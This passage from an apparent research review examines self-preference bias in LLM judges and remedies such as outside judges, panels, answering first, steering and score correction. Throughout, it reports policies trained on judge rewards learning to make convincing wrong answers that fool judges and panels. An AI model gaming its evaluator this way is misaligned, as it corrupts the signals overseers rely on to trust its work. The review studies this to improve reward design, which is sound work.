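The DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues used a fixed rule that always preferred the newer model, without a judge reading the answers. The rule stood in for users who like each update better than the last. A judge that strongly preferred its current style to its earlier one might have the same effect. However, none of the seven traits was a preference for the model's own text, and the experiments used small datasets and only Qwen3 and Llama 3 models.

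## Does a different judge remove the bias?

A different judge removes some causes of self-preference bias, but it usually leaves enough error for a policy to exploit. How much it removes depends on how far the judge is from the policy:

| Judge | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy of the policy | Changes in the judge during training | Recognition, familiarity and shared error |
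| Larger model of the same family | Recognition of the judge's own text, and some shared error | Familiar wording, and mistakes the family has in common |
| Model from another family | Most recognition and familiarity, unless one model learned from the other's text | Mistakes that many models make |
| Panel of several families | Much of any single judge's favoritism | Mistakes that most of the panel make |

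The last three also remove changes in the judge if their weights stay fixed. Few experiments isolate one cause at a time, so parts of the table are inferred from what each cause requires rather than tested directly.

### A frozen copy of the policy

Freezing the judge stops its preferences from shifting toward the policy's latest answers. But at the start of training, it still assigns high probability to the policy's wording and makes the same mistakes as the policy. Training the policy may then weaken these similarities without improving its answers. In Zhou's experiments, the untrained model accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after the policy was trained than before.

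A frozen copy can still support useful training if its task is narrow enough. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 9B to interpret sentiment, humor, intentions and preferences without labeled answers. For each pair of conflicting answers, a frozen copy of the starting model wrote tests that would favor one over the other. If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, for example, a test might be whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checked each test against the clip or text, and the answer with the most support earned the reward. Repeated answers counted once, so an answer gained nothing from being the one the policy gave most often.

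With a frozen judge, Ong and colleagues' method raised scores by 3.2 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks. When the policy judged its own answers directly, the changes ranged from −2.7 to +2.5 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the judge, because the method also replaced a general verdict with specific tests. The study didn't measure self-preference, and an LLM judge scored the benchmark with the largest gain.

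### A larger model of the same family

A larger model from the same family can catch mistakes that the policy can't, but it may still favor the family's wording. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, judges favored answers from their own family even though none of them saw its own text.

Zhou tested whether larger relatives and unrelated judges would catch the wrong answers that Qwen3 4B wrote after training on its own verdicts. Apart from Qwen3 4B, none of these judges had taken part in the training. The last column shows how much more often each judge accepted a correct answer than a wrong one, in percentage points:

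| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Lead of correct answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own model) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 20.7 → 5.1 |

The larger Qwen judges accepted wrong answers less often, but the 14B model, which is more than three times the policy's size, still accepted over three-quarters of them after training. Its verdicts also became much less informative, because the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers fell by more than half.

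### A model from another family

A judge from another model family can't recognize the policy's text as its own and should find the wording less familiar. It should also share fewer of the policy's mistakes, although models from different developers still have many in common. Zhou, Lu, Teehan and colleagues found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) that cross-family checking is more reliable than self-checking.

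A judge that accepts fewer wrong answers can still be unreliable. Gemma accepted more of Qwen's wrong answers than Qwen itself did, both before and after training. Llama accepted far fewer, and the share it accepted rose by only 9 points after training. But the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 75% to 65%, so it too lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The errors also carried over in the opposite direction. Before Gemma 3 12B was trained on its own verdicts, a Qwen3 4B judge accepted 34.5% of its wrong answers. After two training runs in which Gemma's own pass rate rose sharply, the Qwen judge accepted 62% and 64%. After a third run without such a rise, it accepted 31%. Qwen had no part in the training, so Gemma must have produced mistakes that more than one model family has trouble noticing.

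Zhou also trained a Qwen policy on rewards from a Llama judge. The final judge–truth gap averaged 40 percentage points over three runs, compared with 61 points for Qwen3 4B trained on its own verdicts and tested on the same kind of 128-question check. The outside judge may have reduced the problem, but Llama also accepted fewer wrong answers to begin with, so the smaller gap could reflect a stricter judge rather than the change of model family.

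A judge's prompt can matter more than its model family. In the programming test where a judge selected among 16 solutions to each problem, Llama's pass rate was 10.6 points below the true rate with a strict prompt and 72.2 points above it with a lenient one. The solutions were identical, so a comparison between families can change with the wording of the prompt.

### When the policy learned from the judge's text

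Even a judge from another family may be connected to the policy, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied whether judges favor "student" models trained on the judges' own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, using the models that had written the training data as judges.

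For students A and B, with judges of the same names, their measure is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-M_A}{M_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-M_B}{M_B}\right)$$

W_AA is the win rate that judge A gives student A, and M_A is the average of the win rates that the two judges give student A. The terms for B are defined the same way. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other student 40%, both averages are 50% and the leakage is 20%.

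For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, leakage was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%). Both pairs with high leakage include Gemini, so Gemini may have been the main source of the favoritism, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. The measure can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares the two judges with each other rather than with an independent standard of quality.

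Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students:

| Who wrote the student's training text | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
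| A more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |

A judge's influence can therefore pass through an intermediate model almost unchanged. The decline among relatives is harder to interpret because the distant relatives, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older judges, and a judge that votes partly at random will also have a low leakage score.

Explicit recognition doesn't seem to explain the effect. The judges identified their students' writing with 41% to 53% accuracy when they saw one text at a time, and did no better with pairs. Yet the text contained identifying features, since a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time.

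Familiar style is a more likely explanation. In a version of the experiment with Gemini 2.0, another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, which reduced leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording to 11.2%. Leakage between Llama and Gemini fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. As in the style experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, rewriting may also have made the answers more equal in quality.

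Leakage rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Training a student with DPO on the judge's preferences between the student's own answers produced much less leakage (5.2%) than training it to imitate the judge's text. Choosing an independent judge therefore requires considering the policy's training data as well as its model family, but developers often don't disclose that data.

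### Seven outside judges and one small policy

Wang varied the policy and the judge separately in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026). The study trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, pairing them with eight frozen judges from four model lines in 12 combinations. The judge saw a problem and a solution but no answer key. It answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct, and its confidence set the reward.

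Judge acceptance of answers to separate test problems rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never improved by more than 4 points at any check. These are the results for the 0.5B policy, which started with 33% accuracy. The false-positive rates come from its answers to training problems:

| Judge | Test answers accepted, start and step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 | False-positive rate, start and steps 101–150 |
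|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 9% | 45% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 25% | 27% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 11% | 45% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 30% | 28% → 76% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 2% | 43% → 99% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 21% | 27% → 89% |

Training against weak judges made the policy much worse at mathematics. Within each family, the larger judge had a lower false-positive rate after training and reduced the policy's accuracy less. Judges from outside the Qwen family offered no clear advantage. Among the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge had the lowest false-positive rate, even though it came from the same family as the policy.

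To compare judges that started with different false-positive rates, Wang used the fooled fraction:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR₀ is the false-positive rate before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% after, h is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training had lower fooled fractions afterward, with a correlation of −0.69 over the 12 combinations. The interval is wide (−0.94 to −0.14) and was calculated as if the combinations were independent, even though they share policies and judges.

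The judge's lead over the policy predicted the speed of the decline less well. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, in parameters and in an estimate of ability. Yet h reached 0.5 after about 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 with the 7B judge. With so few combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead.

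As a control, Wang trained each policy twice with rewards for correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points in accuracy, so it failed to improve under the judges because of their rewards. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points, which is compatible with no change. Judge error therefore can't fully explain why that policy failed to improve, although it may explain why accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges.

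The experiment doesn't measure self-preference, because the judges never graded other authors' answers for comparison. It used one task, small models and two to four runs per combination, and the judges couldn't reason before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction.

### A panel of judges

A panel reduces the weight of each judge's favoritism, provided that its members don't all favor the same answers. Pombal and colleagues combined the verdicts of five judges from different families by majority vote. They then compared each author's self-preference ratio on the code tests with the ratio that the whole panel produced for that author:

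| Author of the code | Ratio with the author as judge | Ratio with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The ratio fell significantly for four of the five authors. On IFEval, the instruction-following test, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen3 235B's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the changes was statistically significant on its own.

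Most judges had trouble detecting GPT-5's failures, which would raise its ratio even if the panel ignored authorship, so the remaining ratio of 4.18 isn't proof that the panel favors GPT-5. The model that wrote an output has only one of the five votes, so a failed output passes only if at least two other judges accept it. The low ratios for Llama and Gemma probably reflect mistakes that were easier to spot.

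The judges also tended to accept the same failures, and majority voting can't remove an error that three of five judges share. On code tests that every author had failed, all "pass" verdicts were wrong, so judges who agreed to pass a program were making the same error. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.154 on these tests and 0.308 on the equivalent IFEval items, though there were only 60 of those items.

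Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to including accurate judges, and partly to using judges from different model families. Their regression over 2,497 possible panels doesn't establish this, because it predicts the average of the members' individual self-preference ratios rather than the panel's ratio after voting. Its coefficient for accuracy is also positive, so panels of more accurate judges had members with higher ratios on average.

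Zhou combined Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B into a panel that accepted an answer only if all three judges did, a stricter rule than a majority vote. After the policy trained on its own verdicts, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the policy's wrong answers over three runs. In the run with the lowest rate, it accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44% before training, and about 64% of correct ones. Only about a fifth of the answers in that run were correct, so roughly three-quarters of those the panel accepted were wrong.

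Shared errors explain only part of this failure. The three judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92) because each judge was lenient. The correlation between their errors added about 8 points.

To explain the correlation, Zhou assumes that all the judges respond to one signal, s, for how plausible a wrong answer looks. If q_i(s) is the probability that judge i accepts such an answer, then

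$$\text{panel's false-positive rate} = E\left(\prod_i q_i(s)\right) \geq \prod_i E\left(q_i(s)\right)$$

Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing and half look poor, and each of two judges accepts the convincing ones with 90% probability and the poor ones with 10%. Each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, a panel that requires both to accept would pass 25% of wrong answers, but here it passes (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41%. Training that makes more of the wrong answers convincing will then raise the false-positive rate of every judge and of the panel. This assumes that all the judges rely on how convincing an answer looks, which wouldn't be true of a judge that ran the code or checked the arithmetic.

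Panels perform better when the policy hasn't trained against a judge. On wrong programs from an untrained Qwen3 1.7B, three judges had false-positive rates of 45%, 60% and 26%, and all three accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time. That rate is well below the best single judge's, but more than twice the 7% that independent errors would have produced.

Using the unanimous panel as the reward removed much of its advantage. Its false-positive rate on the mathematics problems rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. A Qwen3 14B judge that wasn't used in the reward also went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to accepting 85%. A policy can therefore learn to satisfy judges from several model families at once. A panel made of copies of one model, like the voting ensemble of Tan and colleagues, is even less independent from the start.

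Removing bias from the judge isn't always enough. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to show a bias mainly in its better answers, and selection by unbiased outside reward models still amplified that bias.

### Making the judge write its own answer first

The largest improvement in Zhou's experiments came from changing the judge's procedure while keeping the same model. The original prompt told Qwen3 4B to solve the problem itself before scoring the answer, and to reject the answer if uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Under a stricter procedure, the judge had to commit to its own solution after writing "My answer:" before comparing the two, and could accept only a matching answer. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though they were still visible in the prompt.

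This procedure makes it irrelevant whether the judge recognizes the text or finds it familiar, as long as the judge reaches its own answer independently. It leaves shared error. The judge can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so

$$\text{false-positive rate} \leq 1 - a$$

where a is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong. Qwen3 4B solved about 93% of them, which gives a limit of 7%. The actual rate can be lower because two wrong solutions often produce different answers. The 71.9% under the earlier prompt was far above the limit, a sign that the judge was relying on the proposed answer despite the instruction to solve the problem itself.

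The 1.2% comes from a check of only 128 questions, so it represents about one accepted mistake. On the full set of 1,319 questions, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. A Llama 3.1 8B judge that committed to an answer before judging accepted 3.5% of wrong answers. The benefit of answering first therefore isn't limited to Qwen, and on this task it was much larger than the benefit of using a judge from a different model family.

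However, the procedure changed the order of the steps and also replaced the judge's overall verdict with a fixed matching rule, and Zhou didn't test how much each change contributed. Additional reasoning may also have helped. In the experiments with a Gemma policy, the model that solved the problems could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

The same approach prevented inflation during training. When a Qwen3 4B policy trained on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. With a Gemma policy and a Qwen judge, the false-positive rate stayed near 0.5%. In the three Qwen runs, the reward kept the policy from learning to make convincing mistakes, but its accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

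For the method to work, the task must have an answer that the judge can compare, and the judge must be able to solve the task. Zhou met the second condition partly by suppressing the policy's reasoning, so the same model was far more accurate as a solver than as a policy. On programming problems, where the judge had to sketch its own solution first, the 8B model's gap after selecting among 16 programs fell from 37.8 to 22.7 points. For the 1.7B model, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 58.8 to 63.7 points.

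An essay or a piece of advice has no single correct answer for a judge to check it against. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric before reading the response, but didn't test this.

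## What reduces the bias if the same model must stay the judge?

Having the judge write its own answer first works only when there is an answer to compare, and a panel requires other models. A developer who must keep one judge can change the text it reads, how it reaches a verdict, its activations, its scores or its training. The evidence for most of these remedies comes from single judgments. J-Zero, which trains the judge on labels it didn't produce, is the exception because it ran for ten rounds.

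### Hiding who wrote the answer

If a judge favors an answer because it recognizes the answer as its own, disguising the answer should weaken the preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng tested this with multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model picked an option and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's in both orders, and the researchers kept only consistent verdicts on pairs with exactly one correct answer. In a separate conversation, they asked the judge which answer it had written. Recognition and harmful self-preference had the correlation of 0.63 mentioned earlier.

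An outside model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, a change as small as "large" for "big". These are the results for four of the nine judges:

| Judge | Preferred its own wrong answer, before and after | Recognized its own answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% → 66.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2% → 67.8% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 71.7% → 68.6% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
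| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% → 36.1% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The swap lowered harmful self-preference in every case, but only by 3 to 7 points. Mistral's results are hard to reconcile with self-recognition as the cause of the bias. The model almost never identified its own answer when asked, yet it preferred that answer in 73% of the harmful cases, and the swap reduced its preference the most.

Lower quality probably doesn't explain the effect. Human raters saw no difference between the original and altered versions of 500 answers, and judges reacted more strongly to a swap in their own answer than to one in another model's. But swapping in a synonym also makes a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so the experiment can't separate recognition from familiarity.

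The disguise also makes the judge vote against its own answer in some cases where that answer was correct. Overall accuracy, which includes the pairs where the judge's own answer was correct, rose for six of the nine judges but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Restyling had a larger effect on some programming tasks. Another model rewrote solutions by two 70B Llama models without changing their output on the tests. The judges' accuracy in harmful cases rose in 8 of 12 pairings and fell in none. Against GPT-3.5, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 22.7% to 54.5%, although its recognition of its own code hardly changed (13.6% to 14.3%).

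### Why the preference returns

Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. This should have made them harder to tell apart, but recognition and harmful self-preference both increased.

With the style equalized, the main remaining difference was which option each answer supported. Suppose the judge had wrongly chosen B and the other model had correctly chosen C. The judge still rates B as correct, so it may pick the answer supporting B both when asked which is better and when asked which it wrote. This is another form of the shared-error explanation. It also weakens the correlation of 0.63 as evidence for recognition, because a judge that answered both questions by picking the option it rated correct would produce the same correlation.

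The judge may also have made the other answer worse while paraphrasing it, because it disagreed with that answer's conclusion. The human raters checked the synonym swaps, not the paraphrases, so their verdict doesn't rule this out.

Wording still affected the larger judges' choices. Mahbub and Feng paired the correct option with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with a reason written by the other model. The three larger judges then chose the correct option more often, but the two smaller ones became less accurate.

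Disguising an answer can therefore remove clues in its wording, but it can't remove the judge's belief about which answer is right, and a judge needs such beliefs to do its job. It is also unclear whether disguising answers helps in a loop where the judge wrote every candidate. It could help there only by making the candidates more equally familiar to the judge, which these tests of single judgments didn't examine.

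### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that returns only a label has little opportunity to check an answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared such judges with judges that first wrote out their reasoning (a chain of thought), using tasks with checkable answers. The more reasoning the judges wrote, the less often they chose their own wrong answers.

Other studies found that reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Roytburg and colleagues, who used the swapped-answer control, found that a chain of thought helped inconsistently. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on IFEval. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues had four judges explain their reasoning before choosing between answers of similar quality, and the bias sometimes rose slightly.

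The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 50% of the time. If reasoning lowers these rates to 40% and 30%, harmful self-preference falls by 20 points, but the difference due to authorship is still 10 points. A ratio can also stay the same while the judge improves. If the judge's false-positive rate falls from 20% to 10% for its own outputs and from 10% to 5% for others' outputs, the ratio stays at 2.

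The tasks also differ. On a mathematics problem, a judge that reasons can redo the calculation and find its mistake. When two pieces of advice are equally good, there may be no mistake to find, and the reasoning may only justify the answer the judge already prefers. Raising the effort of a judge that already reasons may also change less than adding reasoning to one that gave only a label.

Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning may even reinforce the bias. They cite scores of 34 to 54 points for the thinking version of Qwen3 235B on three types of task. Those scores are hard to reconcile with the model's overall score of 12.4 points, because the three types make up 86% of the prompts. The version without thinking scores 9.0 overall.

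All four groups tested single judgments. Zhou's training runs with reasoning turned on also made the policy much more accurate, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning on the judge.

### Choosing on one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues proposed a more structured verdict. They measured bias on pairs of answers whose average scores from two benchmark judges differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10:

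$$\text{bias} = \rho_{\text{own}} - \rho_{\text{other}}$$

Here ρ_own is how often a judge picks its own answer in both orders, and ρ_other is how often it picks a designated answer in both orders when other models wrote the pair. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat had a ρ_own of 74.1% and a ρ_other of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Of the 20 models tested, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, at −22.9 points, but it was lenient toward its own failed code in the rubric experiments by Pombal and colleagues, so the direction of a judge's bias can depend on the task.

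One remedy is to have the judge pick the better of the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that wins on at least three of the five criteria wins overall. Yang and colleagues expected this to keep one general impression, such as a familiar style, from deciding the verdict.

The method reduced bias by a reported average of 31.5% across four judges with high bias. Most of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 30.7 points to about 9. The other three judges (DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Gemma 3 models) must have improved by only 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the 31.5% was calculated. The judges remained about as good as before at telling clearly better answers from worse ones.

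A majority vote across qualities can also strengthen a bias. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of favoring its own answer on each of the five qualities, independently. Its answer then wins the vote 68% of the time. The method helps only if asking about each quality separately weakens the judge's preference enough to offset this increase.

The paper is also unclear about the baseline the method improved on, describing it in one place as a direct choice between two answers and in another as separate scores for each answer. The experiment covered only single judgments. In a loop, five comparisons per pair would also require more computation in every round.

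### Changing the judge's activations

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to remove the bias there. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three other models determined whether each of Llama's votes for its own summary was deserved.

The simpler of their two methods subtracts averaged activations, as Ackerman and Panickssery did for self-recognition, but compares unbiased verdicts with biased ones. Adding the resulting vector while the model judges should push it toward unbiased verdicts. The other method learns a vector by adjusting it until the wanted verdict becomes more probable and the biased one less so. The researchers compared both with DPO training on the gold judges' preferences. An ideal remedy would change 100% of the votes in the first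 column below and none in the others:

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself changed | Deserved votes for itself changed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Learned vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Learned vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

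The averaged vector mostly makes the judge vote against its own summaries, good or bad. Suppose Llama votes for itself 100 times and 60 of those votes are correct. When authorship is hidden, the averaged vector corrects 39 of the 40 wrong votes but reverses 52 of the correct ones, so correct verdicts fall from 60 to 47. DPO corrects only about 20 wrong votes but reverses only 7 correct ones, which raises the total to 73. However, DPO trained on examples from all three groups, so part of its advantage may be memorization. A prompt warning the judge about self-preference corrected none of the wrong votes.

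The gold judges' labels are also doubtful where they matter most, which is when they mark a model's vote for its own output as undeserved. People who checked 283 of the gold judges' decisions agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of this kind. By the human standard, more than half of these votes were justified, and changing them made the verdicts worse.

Barzdukas and colleagues tested one small judge on single judgments. In a same-model loop, each update changes the model's activations, so a vector might stop working after a few rounds.

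### Correcting the scores afterward

A statistical correction leaves the judge alone and adjusts its results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, developed one for Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a model gains points for each win and more points for an unexpected one. After judge k compares answers from models i and j, the rating R of model i changes as follows:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\left(r - \sigma(R_i - R_j)\right)$$

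The result r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, σ gives the expected result, and K sets how much one comparison counts. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so the winner gains 16 points when K is 32.

UDA uses a small neural network to set K and replace r with a value between 0 and 1. The network's inputs are numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If the winner closely resembles the judge's answer, the network might set K to 10 and r to 0.7, and the winner would gain only 2 points.

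To train the network, Zhang and colleagues had ten models answer 500 prompts and judge one another. They used no human labels. The training target was the average of the ten judges' ratings, so the method needs other judges, but only during training.

On 100 new prompts, the judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating from the other judges before the correction, and from 15% below to 4% above after it. The judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.89, so a developer who can run all ten would do better to average them.

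Agreement with other judges is also an unreliable target. When the researchers hid the judge's own answer from the network, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the uncorrected figure. The correction can also make an accurate judge worse. If three judges overrate a model by 0, 20 and 40 points, moving each halfway to the average changes their errors to 10, 20 and 30, which leaves the total error the same but gives the accurate judge a bias of 10 points.

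Zhang and colleagues applied UDA only to rankings of models. In a same-model loop, the judge compares several answers from one policy, and all of them may resemble the judge's own answer, so the network would have less information to use.

### Training the judge on labels it did not produce

*J-Zero* comes closest to a same-model loop because it changes the judge during repeated training. Chu, Jeon and colleagues argue that training a judge on its own verdicts could reinforce its biases, so they instead label pairs of answers by how the loop produced them.

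In the loop, a challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The challenger gets more reward for tasks on which the solver scores poorly, while the solver gets more for high scores. Both start from the same small Qwen model. The judge is a separate 8B reward model, not a prompted LLM. It is built on Llama, was already trained on preference data, and shares no weights with the challenger or solver.

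After each round, the judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of pairs:

- In role pairs, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- In subtask pairs, the challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the solver's answer in one attempt. For a family trip to Paris, the parts included transport, hotels, activities and restaurants.

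These labels don't depend on the judge's existing scores, but they can still be wrong. To check them, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in both orders, leaving out ties. Opus agreed with 87.9% of the role labels in the first round and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. For subtask pairs, agreement was only 21.1% in the first round, passed 50% in the fourth and later reached 70% to 80%. Overall, only about 55% of first-round labels agreed with Opus, barely better than chance.

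The ablations, which remove one component at a time, nonetheless favor training the judge. These are the average benchmark scores of the 4B solver:

| Judge training | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No loop (starting model) | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| None (frozen judge) | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Role pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Subtask pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Both | 54.4 | 20.8 |

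The version with a frozen judge produced most of the improvement, but its solver stopped improving after about three rounds, while the full version's solver improved through all ten. Training the judge also helped with a 3B judge, though the overall gain was smaller (1.7 points instead of 3.1). With a Llama 3.2 3B solver, the whole loop added only 0.35 points on open-ended tasks.

Chu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the frozen judge being unable to distinguish among better answers. The solver might also have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, as policies did in the experiments by Zhou and by Wang. Tracking the gap between the judge's scores and the true scores on the checkable tasks would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't report it.

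The ablations also lack the most important comparison here, a judge trained on its own verdicts. Without it, they can't rule out that the gain comes from updating the judge on the solver's latest answers, regardless of where the labels come from.

The study also did not measure self-preference. Role pairs always reward the solver's text, so they could teach the judge to favor the solver's style instead of better answers. The judge's gains on RM-Bench don't rule this out. Chu and colleagues did not test one base model in all three roles, which they leave to future work.
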